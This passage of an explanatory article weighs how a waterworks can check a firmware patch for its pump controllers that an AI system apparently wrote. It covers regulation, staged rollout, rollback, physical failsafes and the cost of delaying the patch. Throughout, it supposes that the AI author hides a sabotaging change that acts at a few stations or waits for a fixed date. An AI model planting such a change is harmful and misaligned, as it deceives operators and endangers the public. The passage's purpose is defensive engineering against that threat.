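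The Act covers origin by requiring protection against unauthorised changes to programs and a secure way of distributing updates. It addresses acceptability in general terms by requiring manufacturers to assess the risks, test regularly and ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It does not require evidence of correspondence. PLCs are not on its lists of products that need stricter assessment, so their manufacturers can generally do the assessment themselves. The Act has a provision for products that are themselves high-risk AI systems, but none for code that an AI system wrote. It also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, which could make hidden changes easier to find because a patch that contains only a repair is much quicker to review.

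The least specific guidance on this point is the set of principles for AI in operational technology that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published with seven partner agencies in December 2025. The principles are voluntary and concern AI that runs in a plant, for example to predict when a generator will fail. They don't mention firmware that a vendor's AI system wrote before delivery. The closest passage is about AI that actively updates control logic, and it recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points where a person can intervene.

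Several of their recommendations would nevertheless help with the tank's patch. Owners should test on separate equipment before touching the live plant, record a known good state they can return to, and make sure that people can take over by hand. They should also demand that vendors list the product's software components and describe any AI features. The list might show that the firmware contains a particular network library, but not who or what wrote it, or what it does. Of the three questions, the principles address acceptability, through testing and human oversight, but barely touch on origin or correspondence.

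### Limiting the damage

A waterworks with 200 pumping stations doesn't have to install the patch everywhere at once. Suppose it starts with 10 stations and waits for 30 days, and a hidden change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting at any one station on any one day. The chance that it acts at least once during the trial is

$$1 - 0.999^{10 \times 30} \approx 0.26$$

or about one in four. That is not much of a detector, but it limits the harm. With the patch at all 200 stations, the waterworks could expect about six incidents in the same month. Staged installation is less useful if the hidden change waits for a fixed date, because the date may fall after the last station has the patch.

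If something goes wrong, the waterworks needs an earlier version to return to. A stored file may not be enough, because the running firmware usually helps to install its replacement, and a hidden change could interfere with that. Some controllers also block older versions to protect against intruders. An engineer can avoid both problems by swapping in a spare controller that already runs the earlier firmware. That firmware still has the network flaw that the patch was meant to repair, so the engineer should keep the spare off the network. If an AI system also wrote the previous patch, the last trustworthy version may be even older.

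The most reliable protection involves no software. If the firmware leaves the pump running past H, a float switch a few centimetres higher can cut the pump's power directly. If the switch sticks, an overflow pipe can carry the water away safely, provided it can take as much as the pump delivers. On pressurised equipment, a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. These devices work whether the fault is a hidden change or an honest mistake, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

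Somebody has to think of the harm in advance, as with a formal specification. The float switch doesn't help the town if the firmware never starts the pump, and it doesn't stop the firmware from switching the pump on and off until the motor burns out. A separate low-level alarm and a relay that limits how often the motor can start would deal with those two cases. But a tank can fail in far fewer ways than its firmware can misbehave, so the list of harms is shorter and easier to complete.

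Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering around this idea. Engineers first choose the few events that would harm the organisation most. They assume that a skilled attacker is already inside the system and work out which equipment the attacker would have to control to cause each event. Then they change the plant so that the event can't happen or does less damage, preferably by means that no software can override. The assumption that the attacker is already inside fits the case of a hostile author, who doesn't need to break in.

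Larger plants often use a safety controller, a separate computer that shuts the process down when a reading becomes dangerous. In 2017 intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safety controller also loses much of its independence if the same AI system patches both it and the PLC. If the waterworks uses a safety controller, it should choose one from a different vendor than the PLC's and should not update both in the same week.

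Manual operation is another fallback, but only if someone still knows how to do it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. The waterworks can check whether its staff still have those skills by running the pump by hand for a day each year.

### The cost of waiting

The patch fixes a known flaw in the controller, and that flaw remains open while the checks run. Attackers are already targeting PLCs, so too much checking can make the tank less safe.

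A rough comparison shows how the balance works. Let $d$ be the number of extra days the checks take and $q$ the chance per day that someone exploits the flaw. Let $h$ be the chance that the patch contains a hidden change, and $c$ the chance that the checks find it. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses from an exploited flaw and from a hidden change, waiting is worthwhile when

$$d \times q \times L_1 < h \times c \times L_2$$

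Nobody knows the real values, but suppose that checking a patch takes 30 days, the flaw it fixes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exploited each day, 1 patch in 10,000 contains a hidden change, and the checks would find half of those changes. Waiting for the checks then carries a 0.3% risk of an attack through the flaw and avoids a 0.005% risk of installing a hidden change. The delay is justified only if the hidden change would do more than 60 times as much damage as the attack. That is conceivable, because a hidden change could act at every station at once, but it is a strong assumption to make about an ordinary patch.

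The waterworks can make waiting safer by isolating the controller until the checks are finished. If disconnecting it from outside networks cuts the daily risk to one in a million, the risk over 30 days of waiting is only 0.003%, and the delay is worthwhile even if both kinds of damage are equally bad. However, someone may have to drive to the station to read the level, and an intruder already on the local network can still reach the controller.

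Operators can also decide which checks must finish before a patch is installed. An automatic rebuild is usually quick, and the vendor or a laboratory can run it before the patch reaches any customer. If a thorough source review takes weeks, an urgent patch could go to the first ten stations after the rebuild and a bench test, while the review continues. A patch that only adds a feature is less urgent, so the waterworks can wait for every check to finish.

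Installing first is reasonable only if the waterworks can reverse the decision quickly, and reversal can take years when equipment is spread across a country. Huawei's equipment in Britain included a very large number of circuit boards with an outdated operating system. Work on the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, and the last quarter was still waiting at the start of 2021. A waterworks should therefore have the spare controllers and a schedule for removing the patch ready before installing it at the first station.
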